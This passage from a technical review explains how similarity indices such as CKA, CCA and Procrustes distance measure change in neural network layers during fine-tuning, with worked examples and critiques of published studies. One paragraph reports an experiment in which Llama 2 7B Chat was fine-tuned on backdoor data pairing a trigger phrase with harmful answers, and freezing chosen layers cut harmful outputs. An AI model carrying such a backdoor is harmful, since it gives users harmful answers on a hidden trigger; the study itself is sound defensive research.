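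*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) proves that Procrustes distance has this property. Call the three representations A, B and C. Let Q₁ be the rotation that best aligns B to A, and Q₂ the one that best aligns C to B.

1. Applying Q₂ and then Q₁ to C is itself a rotation, though perhaps not the best one for aligning C to A. So d(A, C) is at most ‖A − CQ₂Q₁‖.
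2. Ordinary distance obeys the triangle inequality, so this is at most ‖A − BQ₁‖ + ‖BQ₁ − CQ₂Q₁‖.
3. Rotating two matrices together doesn't change the distance between them, so the last term equals ‖B − CQ₂‖.
4. The total is d(A, B) + d(B, C).

The argument holds for reflections too, but it fails for the squared distance, and 1 − CKA also violates the triangle inequality. A layer with one active neuron shows this. The neuron's activations on n examples form a vector in n-dimensional space. Suppose fine-tuning rotates this vector by 30 degrees by the checkpoint and by another 30 degrees, in the same plane, by the end. CKA between any two versions is the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses this construction for a related proof.

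| Measure | Base to checkpoint | Checkpoint to final | Sum | Base to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| √(1 − CKA) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Measured by 1 − CKA, the total change is larger than the sum of the changes over its two halves. Small steps make the problem worse. If the arrow keeps turning in one direction over ten checkpoints, each with a CKA of 0.99 to the one before, the final model has a CKA of only 0.29 to the base. A researcher who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

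The dissimilarity 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality, but simple transformations of CKA satisfy it. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, and Williams and colleagues point out that the angle itself, arccos(CKA), satisfies the inequality. So does √(1 − CKA), which is proportional to the straight-line distance between the two Gram matrices once each has unit norm. Both put pairs of layers in the same order as 1 − CKA, so a ranking of layers by change stays the same. The choice of measure matters when researchers add distances, compare stages or cluster models.

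Violations also occur in real data. Using an index that equals half the squared Procrustes distance at unit norm, Williams and colleagues found violations involving 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image classifiers. RSA with Spearman correlation gave violations involving 14 of the brain pairs. They expected violations to be most common when many representations lie close together, as they do in a series of checkpoints from one fine-tuning run.

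With a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, a researcher can also compare the length of the path a layer took with the distance between its endpoints. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) does this for networks learning parity tasks, using a relative of Procrustes distance. The path to 75 percent accuracy was 1.01 times as long as the direct distance on the simplest task and about 4.2 times as long on the hardest, where comparing only the endpoints would miss much of the change. Under 1 − CKA this ratio can fall below 1, as it does in the table (0.50 to 0.75), and then it can't sensibly be interpreted as a measure of how indirect the path was.

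Researchers can also use CKA unchanged by comparing every pair of checkpoints directly. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) plotted each layer's CKA between many pairs of training times for image classifiers trained for 4,000 epochs. The plots showed blocks of training times with similar representations, without adding up the changes between successive checkpoints.

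### Properties of the indices

The table below assumes centered columns, unit norm for Procrustes distance and an RBF bandwidth tied to the median distance. Under these conditions, multiplying all activations by a constant changes none of the indices. The compute requirements are for n examples and p neurons in each layer, and they matter mainly when a study compares many layers and checkpoints. The last column shows whether the score still depends on what the layers contain when neurons outnumber examples. Even when it does, unrelated layers can score well above zero similarity.

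| Index | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Range (identical layers) | Triangle inequality | Main cost | Usable when p ≥ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | 0 to 1 (1) | After arccos | np² + p³ | No |
| SVCCA | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cutoff | 0 to 1 (1) | No | np² + p³ | Only if few components survive |
| PWCCA | No, only by reordering neurons | No | 0 to 1 (1) | No | np² + p³ | No |
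| Linear CKA | Yes | No | 0 to 1 (1) | After arccos or √(1 − CKA) | np² or n²p, whichever is smaller | Yes |
| RBF CKA | Yes | No | 0 to 1 (1) | After arccos or √(1 − CKA) | n²p | Yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Yes | No | −1 to 1 (1) | After arccos | n²p, plus sorting for Spearman | Yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | No, only by reordering neurons | No | −1 to 1 (1) | After arccos | n²p, plus sorting for Spearman | Yes |
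| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | 0 to 1.41, or 0 to 2 squared (0) | Yes, unless squared | np² + p³ | Yes |

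## Why the indices disagree about the same pair of layers

The table of properties shows which changes leave each index unchanged, but fine-tuning is rarely a pure rotation or a pure stretch. It usually alters some directions in a layer much more than others, and the indices disagree mostly because they weight those directions differently.

### Three indices as one weighted sum

Each principal component of X gives every example a position along it, so it supplies a column of n numbers, and so does each component of Y. Let cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across examples, between component i of X and component j of Y. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its component i, and μⱼ the variance of Y along its component j. Kornblith and colleagues show that mean squared CCA, linear regression and linear CKA all add up the same squared correlations over every pair of components, with different weights:

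mean squared CCA = Σ cᵢⱼ² / p

regression R² = Σ λᵢcᵢⱼ² / Σ λᵢ

linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / (√Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ²)

Here R² is the fraction of the variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains. The formula for CKA takes four steps:

1. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so rotate both layers until each neuron is one principal component.
2. Each entry of YᵀX is then, up to a constant that cancels, the covariance of two components, √λᵢ × √μⱼ × cᵢⱼ.
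3. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives the numerator.
4. XᵀX now has the variances λᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √Σ λᵢ². The same holds for Y.

Rescaling every component of both layers to variance 1 before step 2 removes λ and μ and gives CCA. Rescaling only the components of Y gives regression. If a component has a hundredth of the variance of the largest one in both layers, its weight relative to the largest is 1 in CCA, 1/100 in regression and 1/10,000 in CKA.

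Separately trained networks mainly share their largest principal components (about ten in the penultimate layer of the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues examined). CKA gives nearly all its weight to these components, which helps explain why it matched the layers of such networks much better than CCA did.

Procrustes distance doesn't reduce to this sum, but Ding and colleagues compare it with CCA and CKA in a special case. Suppose X and Y have the same components and fine-tuning has changed only their sizes, so that the singular values are s₁, s₂, … before and t₁, t₂, … after. Every canonical correlation is then 1, so CCA shows no change at all. The other two indices become

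squared Procrustes distance = Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

linear CKA = Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / (√Σ sᵢ⁴ × √Σ tᵢ⁴)

Each term in CKA is a product of four singular values, so the largest singular values mostly determine the score. If a layer's singular values are 10 and 1 and fine-tuning triples the smaller one, CKA is 0.997, while the squared Procrustes distance between the two representations, each scaled to unit norm, is 0.04.

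### Replacing a small component

In the earlier example of a layer with two uncorrelated neurons, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1, fine-tuning could instead leave the large neuron unchanged and replace the small one with an unrelated signal of the same variance. The large neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning would then have a correlation of 1, and every other correlation between the old and new neurons would be 0.

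- **Linear CKA** is 100 × 100 / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999.
- **Mean CCA** is (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5.
- **SVCCA** with the 99 percent variance cutoff is 1.0. The large component holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 percent, so the cutoff removes the small one from both layers.
- **PWCCA** has weights of 10 and 1, the standard deviations, which gives 10/11, or 0.91.
- **Squared Procrustes distance** is 2 − 2 × 100/101, or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

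A classifier on this layer that outputs "yes" whenever the small neuron is above its average would give unrelated outputs after fine-tuning, matching its earlier ones on about half of the examples. Training a new linear classifier on the fine-tuned layer wouldn't recover the old outputs either, because the layer no longer contains the signal. If nothing downstream uses the small neuron, however, the CKA score is the fairer summary.

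The SVCCA score here is sensitive to small changes in variance. If the large component had a variance of 98 instead of 100, it would hold 98.99 percent of the total, just under the 99 percent cutoff, so SVCCA would keep both components and the score would drop from 1.0 to 0.5.

Small components can add up in language models, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of components rather than two. Suppose that one component has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each, and that fine-tuning replaces the hundred small ones. Half of the layer's variance is then new. With enough examples to make chance correlations negligible, the scores are as follows.

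| Index | One small component replaced | A hundred small components replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Regression R² | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent of variance | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A researcher who saw only the CKA scores would conclude that fine-tuning had barely touched either layer.

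### Agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the weights in terms of what a later neuron could read from the layer. They choose a target output for the neuron, one number per example, and find the best readout weights for X and Y separately. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs example by example, sum the products and average the sum over random targets.

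With a penalty on large readout weights, the normalised average agreement between the readouts from X and Y equals linear CKA. With a penalty on large outputs, it equals mean squared CCA. Under the weight penalty, the best readout multiplies the part of the target along each component by that component's variance. In the two-neuron layer, this amplifies the large component 100 times as much as the small one, so the readouts from X and Y agree almost perfectly on average.

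An average over random targets is a poor guide to any particular target. If the target is the old small component, the readout from the fine-tuned layer is zero, so the agreement is zero too, even though CKA is 0.9999. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for one fixed task could suit researchers with a specific hypothesis. That includes researchers who know which task the fine-tuned model must still perform.

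The same framework relates CKA to Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts, and that similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance when the layer's participation ratio is low. This ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², estimates how many components account for the variance. It is 1.02 for the two-neuron layer, where CKA and Procrustes distance both indicate little change, and about 4 for the layer with a hundred small components, where they disagree sharply.

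### Evidence from real recordings

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested these weights on recordings of neurons in monkeys. In five datasets, they replaced one principal component at a time with noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original. For component k, their approximations amount to

1 − CKA ≈ λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²

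squared Procrustes distance ≈ 2λₖ / Σ λᵢ

and the measured scores matched them well. If ten components have equal variance, replacing one lowers CKA to 0.9 and gives a squared Procrustes distance of 0.2, a tenth of its range. The two indices then agree. They diverge when a few components hold most of the variance.

Cloos and colleagues gradually adjusted random noise to raise its similarity score against a recording. The noise came to match the recording's smaller components fairly early when they raised the Procrustes score, but only as the score approached 1 when they raised CKA. The results hardly changed when they repeated the experiment with random data that had the same variance along each component as the recording. So the distribution of variance largely determines how much of a layer must be matched to reach a given score.

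Any fixed threshold for "similar" is doubtful, because the score that indicates a good match varies with the index and the dataset. Cloos and colleagues optimised data to resemble neural recordings, then found the score on each index at which a classifier could extract most of the task information from that data. In one recording, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. For their rescaled Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 in one recording and 0.8 in another. In one dataset, optimised data with a CKA close to 1 still held less task information than the recording.

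Language models show a similar pattern. In the component-deletion test on BERT, Ding and colleagues found that CKA detected the damage only when 97 percent of the components had been deleted. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85 percent, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 70 percent, and PWCCA at about 55 percent, when accuracy had fallen to 75 percent. This order is expected from the weights, but the thresholds also depend on how much each index changes with the random seed.

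### Near neighbours and overall layout

Large components mostly determine which examples are far apart, while small ones help determine which are closest. Suppose the two-neuron layer has normally distributed activations on 1,000 examples. An example near the centre has about 80 others within one unit of it along the large component. The small component heavily influences which of those 80 are its nearest neighbours, so replacing it changes most of them. The replacement hardly affects the long distances, so RSA with Euclidean distances stays close to 1.

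Ordinary RSA gives every pair of examples the same weight, and few pairs are near neighbours. With 10,000 sentences there are about 50 million pairs. If each sentence has 50 near neighbours, at most 500,000 of those pairs, or 1 percent, are neighbours in a given model.

Some indices compare only which examples are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues describe mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how much each example's k nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations, regardless of exact distances. They also describe a version of CKA that uses only pairs that are neighbours in both. But an overlap of 0.3 and an RSA score of 0.5 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether two models' representations are less similar in their neighbours than in their overall layout.

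Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, propose neighbourhood-weighted RSA to make that comparison. It works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of examples in each model, and rank all the pairs by distance.
2. Give a pair a weight of 1 if either example is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and a weight of 0 otherwise. (A graded version lets the weight decline smoothly with distance.)
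3. Compute the weighted correlation between the two models' ranks, keeping the ranks from step 1.

When k covers all the other examples, every weight is 1 and the result is ordinary Spearman RSA.

Wu and Khosla first tested the method on an artificial dataset of 20 points in five classes. When they kept the arrangement of points within each class but moved the classes around, the score was 1.00 for neighbourhoods of up to three points and 0.14 for all pairs. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points within them, the score was −0.16 for the single nearest neighbour and 0.93 for all pairs. Fine-tuning could plausibly cause either kind of change, since training a classifier might push whole groups of inputs apart and training on fine distinctions might rearrange inputs within a group.

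They then compared 16 language models, from BERT to Mistral 7B, on sentences from two web collections. The score was about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5 percent of the sentences, 0.31 at 20 percent and 0.53 for all pairs. The models were broadly similar in which sentences they placed far apart, but much less similar in which they placed close together.

The score of 0.10 understates how similar the two models' neighbourhoods are, because the selection rule lowers scores for small neighbourhoods. In two unrelated models, the selected pairs are close in one model and at any distance in the other. If nearest neighbours are also among the closest pairs overall, the expected correlation is about −0.6, compared with 0 for all pairs. The similarity is still far lower than in the simulation that preserved neighbourhoods exactly. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original model's weights, so it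 probably keeps more of the original's neighbourhoods than these two different pretrained models share.

### Two indices on fine-tuned image classifiers

Researchers typically use a single index, as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, although different indices can lead to different conclusions about which networks are alike. Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas used two indices in *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*. They took three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50) and fine-tuned each on images of animals, indoor and outdoor scenes, and fruit on white backgrounds. After each pass through the data, they compared selected layers with their pretrained versions.

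Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues compared each filter (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron) with the same filter before fine-tuning, then averaged the results over the layer. Unlike the usual calculation on a whole layer, this uses the correspondence between neurons that fine-tuning tends to preserve. They used two indices, Procrustes distance and a shape metric from Williams and colleagues. The shape metric first rescales the components part of the way towards equal variance, so its component weights fall between those of Procrustes distance and CCA.

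Early layers changed least by both indices, and distances mostly grew as fine-tuning continued. The networks changed most on fruit. For VGG19, the average distance was 0.92 on fruit, 0.35 on animals and 0.33 on scenes, and for ResNet50 it was 0.75, 0.41 and 0.55. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues attribute the larger change on fruit to the images' white backgrounds, which are unlike those in ImageNet. But they also trained the fruit models with a learning rate ten times as high, which could account for some or all of the difference.

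The correlation between the two indices averaged 0.83, which Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues interpret as general agreement. But the standard deviation was 0.43. With that average, it could have been at most about 0.4 if every correlation had been between 0 and 1, so the indices must have been negatively correlated in some comparisons. The two indices are also closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, CKA and CCA would be.

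The study criticises earlier work on fine-tuning for using only linear CKA, on few datasets and architectures, and attributes conflicting findings to this. It did not compute CKA on its own networks, so it can't show that CKA would have given a different answer. Its finding that early layers change least matches the pattern usually found with CKA.

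## What the indices have reported about fine-tuned models

Researchers using these indices usually find that fine-tuning barely changes early layers and changes late layers most. This finding helped make the indices popular because it suggests that a model keeps its general abilities in the lower layers and adapts to the new task near the output. Researchers have also used similarity scores to decide which layers to train, freeze or remove.

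### BERT fine-tuned on three tasks

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) reported an early and influential version of the finding in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT base on three tasks and compared each layer with the same layer of pretrained BERT. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and working out the grammatical links between the words of a sentence (dependency parsing).

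Merchant and colleagues used RSA, though some later papers cite this as a CKA result. They compared models on 5,000 tokens picked at random from Wikipedia sentences. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of pairs of tokens, then took the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of similarities. They pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on every task and averaged the scores.

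Unlike CKA, cosine similarity can change when the same vector is added to every activation, unless one centers the activations first. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every token's activation, RSA based on uncentered cosine similarity could fall while CKA stayed at 1.

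The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task. The model fine-tuned on MNLI changed least, and its second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with pretrained BERT. The SQuAD model stayed close to pretrained BERT through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. All these scores come from Wikipedia text, but the MNLI and SQuAD models differed more from pretrained BERT on text from their own tasks.

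To check the RSA result, Merchant and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while freezing progressively more layers, starting from the lowest. On MNLI, performance held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. On SQuAD it dropped markedly once three or fewer layers were trainable, and on parsing it dropped sooner. The tasks that needed the most trainable layers were the ones for which RSA had shown the deepest changes.

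The freezing experiment shows that the upper layers can learn the task alone, but not that the task has to be learned there. Merchant and colleagues also removed upper layers from pretrained BERT before fine-tuning it. The first three layers were enough to perform comparably to the full model on MNLI, and the first five were enough on SQuAD. So three layers can learn MNLI, even though ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes them and mostly changes the layers near the top. They suggest that this pattern may be partly due to the training method, because the error signal starts at the output and weakens on its way down.

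They also found that fine-tuning removed little linguistic information. They trained probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the grammatical roles of phrases, on each fine-tuned model. No probe score fell by more than 3 points out of 100, and after fine-tuning on parsing, the score for identifying phrases rose by more than 4 points.

### Blocks of similar layers

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) introduced CKA to this line of work in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*. They fine-tuned three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language-understanding tasks. Each row of their matrices held one validation example's activations at the special token whose final activations feed the classifier. They compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, and the layers of each fine-tuned model with one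 another.

In nearly all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers fell into two blocks, with high CKA inside each block and low CKA between them. In a 24-layer ALBERT fine-tuned on a small dataset of sentence pairs, the blocks were roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14. The early block resembled the pretrained model, while the late block resembled none of the pretrained layers.

If the late layers all hold much the same representation, the topmost ones may add little. Phang and colleagues tested this by feeding an intermediate layer's activations straight to the classifier, with no further training. RoBERTa without its top four layers scored 95.5 percent on Yelp review sentiment, compared with 96.1 percent for the whole model. ELECTRA, which mostly lacked the block structure, performed extremely poorly after losing almost any number of layers. CKA had therefore distinguished ELECTRA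 from the models that could lose their top layers.

This success involved CKA between layers of one model, but it weakens the usual interpretation of CKA between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. The top layers that could be removed from RoBERTa belonged to the block that differed most from the pretrained model. A layer can therefore have a very low CKA score against its pretrained counterpart and still contribute almost nothing to the task.

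### Language and protein models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same broad pattern in larger models, but the size of the drop varies widely. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 inputs from each test set and averaging the activations over each input's tokens. In the largest model, linear CKA stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. Li and colleagues likewise found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of their models' layers.

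Zhao and colleagues call the drop "precipitous", though 0.94 is still a high score. They also measured how far the mean activation had moved. This distance changed much more, from below 1 for most of the network to above 12 in the last five layers. Centering removes this shift, so it did not affect the CKA score.

The drop is much larger in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, which covers models of two to eight layers trained from scratch and then fine-tuned to answer questions about who did what to whom. CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. There is some evidence that these changes mattered, since full fine-tuning of the largest model reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 65.8, compared with 44.7 when the transformer layers stayed frozen. But all the layers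 were frozen at once, so the comparison doesn't show which ones were responsible.

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*, fine-tuned only a slice of a weight matrix, meaning a few adjacent rows or columns, and kept the rest frozen. They first trained a model on MRPC, a dataset for detecting paraphrases, then fine-tuned it on six tasks with slices 1, 3, 5 or 7 rows or columns wide. On the two paraphrase tasks, linear CKA with the MRPC-trained model stayed high even for the wider slices. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, it fell as the slices widened, most of all in the upper layers. They conclude that tasks unlike the model's earlier training need broader updates.

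In this comparison, training more weights lowered CKA on the unfamiliar tasks. But one of the paraphrase tasks was MRPC itself, so a high score there is unsurprising. Kowsher and colleagues also didn't test whether the drift in the upper layers caused the performance gains.

*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* mainly examines whether QLoRA changes a model in the same way as full fine-tuning, using 14 models and six prediction tasks, such as the brightness of a fluorescent protein. In nearly all the models, linear CKA between the QLoRA and fully fine-tuned versions was very high in the early layers and lower in the middle or late ones. In the Profluent-E1 family, CKA stayed close to 1 until the last layers. In Ankh Base, the two versions diverged in the early and middle layers and converged at the end.

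The study concludes that QLoRA broadly resembles full fine-tuning but changes the representations less. A high score between two fine-tuned models is weak evidence of that resemblance, because both started from the same pretrained weights. If neither had moved far, they would be similar regardless of what they had learned. In a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict solubility, for example, the two versions were nearly identical at every layer, but the models generally performed poorly on this task. To check what each layer holds, the study also predicted a protein's label from the ten proteins with the most similar activations. These predictions were generally worse after QLoRA than after full fine-tuning. The study did not freeze, swap or remove any layers.

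### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning a model that already handles images and text. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) conclude in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of such a model's layers and leaves the early and middle ones intact.

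Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion. They compared two versions of the OpenVLA model, one that outputs movements as discrete tokens and one that outputs them as continuous numbers. Both had already been fine-tuned for robot control, so the comparison doesn't include the original pretrained model. For each layer, they averaged the activations over 50 images from each of four sets of tasks and computed the cosine similarity between the two versions' averages. It was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 over layers 16 to 28, and was 0.917 to 0.938 in the last layer.

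Grant and colleagues compared only mean activations, which CKA discards. Fine-tuning could completely rearrange the examples' activations in layer 10 without changing their mean, and the cosine similarity would still be 1. So these scores can't establish that the first two thirds of the network stayed the same.

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports a more dramatic result for CKA. After ordinary fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, CKA for text tokens fell with depth, reaching 0.34 at layer 24, and the model lost much of its ability to answer questions about images. With an added training objective that keeps each layer's activations close to those of the pretrained model, the average CKA was 0.95. Because the objective rewards this closeness, the high score mainly confirms that the training worked as designed.

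The tokens whose representations change most during fine-tuning differ between models. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which measures CKA between checkpoints, reports that π0.5 changed most in its representations of text, whereas OpenVLA changed mainly in those of images and of images and text combined. *One Model to Translate Them All?* reports a similar split in language models fine-tuned to translate into different languages. At layer 36, the models' CKA with one another was often above 0.95 on the text to be translated, but in some cases below 0.20 on the translation. A single score for the layer would have averaged over this difference.

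*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) reports a counterexample to the usual pattern. It compares the 40 layers of Llama 3.2 Vision before and after fine-tuning to estimate flood depth from photographs. CKA was lowest in the middle, at 0.395 in layer 17, and rose to 0.725 by layer 30. Probes found information about flood depth mainly in layers 23 to 38. The paper infers that fine-tuning works in two stages, with the earlier layers reorganising features and the later ones computing the depth, but neither CKA nor the probes can test this.

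### How changes accumulate with depth

Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so its activations also reflect changes made to earlier layers. A similarity curve that falls with depth therefore does not by itself show that fine-tuning altered the weights of the late layers more than those of the early ones.

Because of the residual connection, a transformer layer's output is its input plus whatever the layer computes. Let h be the pretrained model's input to a layer, and h + d the fine-tuned model's input, so that d is the difference inherited from earlier layers. Let f be what the pretrained layer computes and g what the fine-tuned layer computes. The pretrained output is h + f(h), and the fine-tuned output is h + d + g(h + d). Subtracting one from the other gives

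difference after the layer = d + [f(h + d) − f(h)] + [g(h + d) − f(h + d)]

The term d is the inherited difference, which passes through unchanged. The first bracket is the pretrained layer's response to the altered input. Only the last bracket comes from changes to this layer's own weights. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 1, the last bracket would be zero in every later layer, but those layers would generally still score below 1.

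A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the pretrained activations have the same variance in every direction and at every depth. Suppose also that each layer's weight change adds an unrelated disturbance with 2 percent of that variance, which later layers pass on unaltered. After k layers the disturbance has 2k percent of the original variance, and with enough examples

CKA = 1 / (1 + 0.02k)

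The score falls from 0.98 after the first layer to 0.83 after the tenth and about 0.63 after the thirtieth. The curve looks like the ones in the literature, even though fine-tuning disturbed every layer equally.

ALBERT's layers all share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of every layer by the same amount. Phang and colleagues still found that the early layers of fine-tuned ALBERT models resembled their pretrained counterparts and the late layers didn't. Differences in weight change between layers can't explain that pattern.

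In other models, the late layers' weights may well change more. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models and measured how much each layer's weights changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last. The falling CKA curve probably reflects both the larger weight changes in late layers and the accumulation of changes from earlier ones, but we can't tell from the curve how much each contributes.

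Accumulated differences don't always lower the similarity score, because later layers can add a large component that both models share. The difference inherited from earlier layers then makes up a smaller part of the total. This could explain why CKA recovered after layer 17 in the flood model, but the recovery doesn't show that fine-tuning left the later layers' weights unchanged.

A researcher can isolate one layer's contribution by running the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of that layer on the pretrained model's activations and comparing their outputs. The inherited difference d is then zero, so any difference between the outputs comes from the layer's own weights.

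### Training, freezing and removing layers

Because knowing where the weights changed doesn't show which changes the model needs, researchers have to intervene to find out, as Merchant and colleagues and Phang and colleagues did. More recent interventions don't always support the idea that adaptation happens in the layers with the lowest CKA.

Zhao and colleagues divided their models into five equal groups of layers and applied LoRA updates to selected groups, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reached 37.5 percent accuracy when they trained one middle group, compared with 28 percent when they spread the updates over all the layers. Training only the top group, where CKA had fallen most, did badly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it gave 13.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent for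 all the layers.

Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model more finely, into ten groups of layers, gave a similar result on recognising toxic text. Accuracy was highest for the fifth group, at 47.7 percent, and lowest for the last, at 38.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low CKA in the final layers as a sign that new information overwrites old information there. Their experiments do show that a limited number of updates works better in the middle layers. They also swapped groups of layers between the base and instruction-tuned models, but accuracies on a general-knowledge test differed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to support a conclusion.

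CKA may be more useful for choosing layers when researchers compute it between layers of the model before fine-tuning. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) used the last token of each input and averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours. A low average marks a change point, where the representation shifts quickly from one layer to the next. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the change points were between layers 8 and 14.

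They then fine-tuned the model and restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their earlier weights, one group at a time. A larger rise in error meant that the model depended more on the changes to those layers. Across five chat or instruction-tuned models and five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's average CKA and this rise in error ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. The model thus depended most on the changes to the layers at the change points. Liu and colleagues describe these as the layers that fine-tuning modifies most, but the swap measures how much the model needs a change, not how large the change is.

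For the base Llama 2 7B, the correlations ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15. The method therefore seems to work for models that have already had some instruction tuning, but there is little evidence that it works for a base model.

Liu and colleagues also tested their prediction by training only five layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The error fell faster when they trained the five layers with the lowest average CKA than when they trained the five with the highest, and came close to that of full fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on data containing a backdoor, a trigger phrase paired with harmful answers. With every layer trainable, 35 percent of the model's answers on a safety test were harmful. Freezing the five high-CKA layers reduced this to 17.7 percent, and freezing the five low-CKA layers reduced it to 9 percent.

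These are among the strongest tests in this literature because they used CKA to choose the layers in advance. Their weakness is the comparison group. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the representation changed little from one layer to the next after layer 15, so the high-CKA layers were probably mostly in the upper half of the network. The benefit might come from choosing middle layers rather than from the CKA scores. Comparing the chosen layers with other middle layers would help separate the two explanations.

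*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses the same kind of score to remove layers from robotics models. It treats a layer as redundant if its CKA with a neighbouring layer is high, and deletes such layers before fine-tuning. This removed up to 66 percent of a model's layers and cut the resources needed to train and run the model by up to half. The smaller models remained competitive on three simulated benchmarks and ten real-world tasks. However, the remaining layers could have learned to compensate for the deletions during fine-tuning. Phang and colleagues removed layers without any further training, so theirs is the stricter test of whether the removed layers were redundant.

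## Sample size, layer width and chance-level scores

Under the standard formula, two unrelated layers have a CKA score above 0 that depends on the number of examples and the width of the layers. With wide layers and few examples, this score can be about 0.8. A score of 0.8 between a pretrained layer and its fine-tuned copy may therefore be no higher than chance.

### The score of two unrelated layers

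Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution. CKA compares the Gram matrices K and L, and the score follows from the typical size of their entries:

1. Each diagonal entry of K is one example's inner product with itself, a sum of p squares, so it is about p.
2. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0, and its square averages p.
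3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up. The n diagonal products are each about p², while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. The total is about np².
4. The squared entries of K add up to about np² from the diagonal and n²p from everything else. The same holds for L.
5. Therefore CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p).

Centering barely changes this. The table gives the chance-level score for two common layer widths.

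| Examples | 768 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
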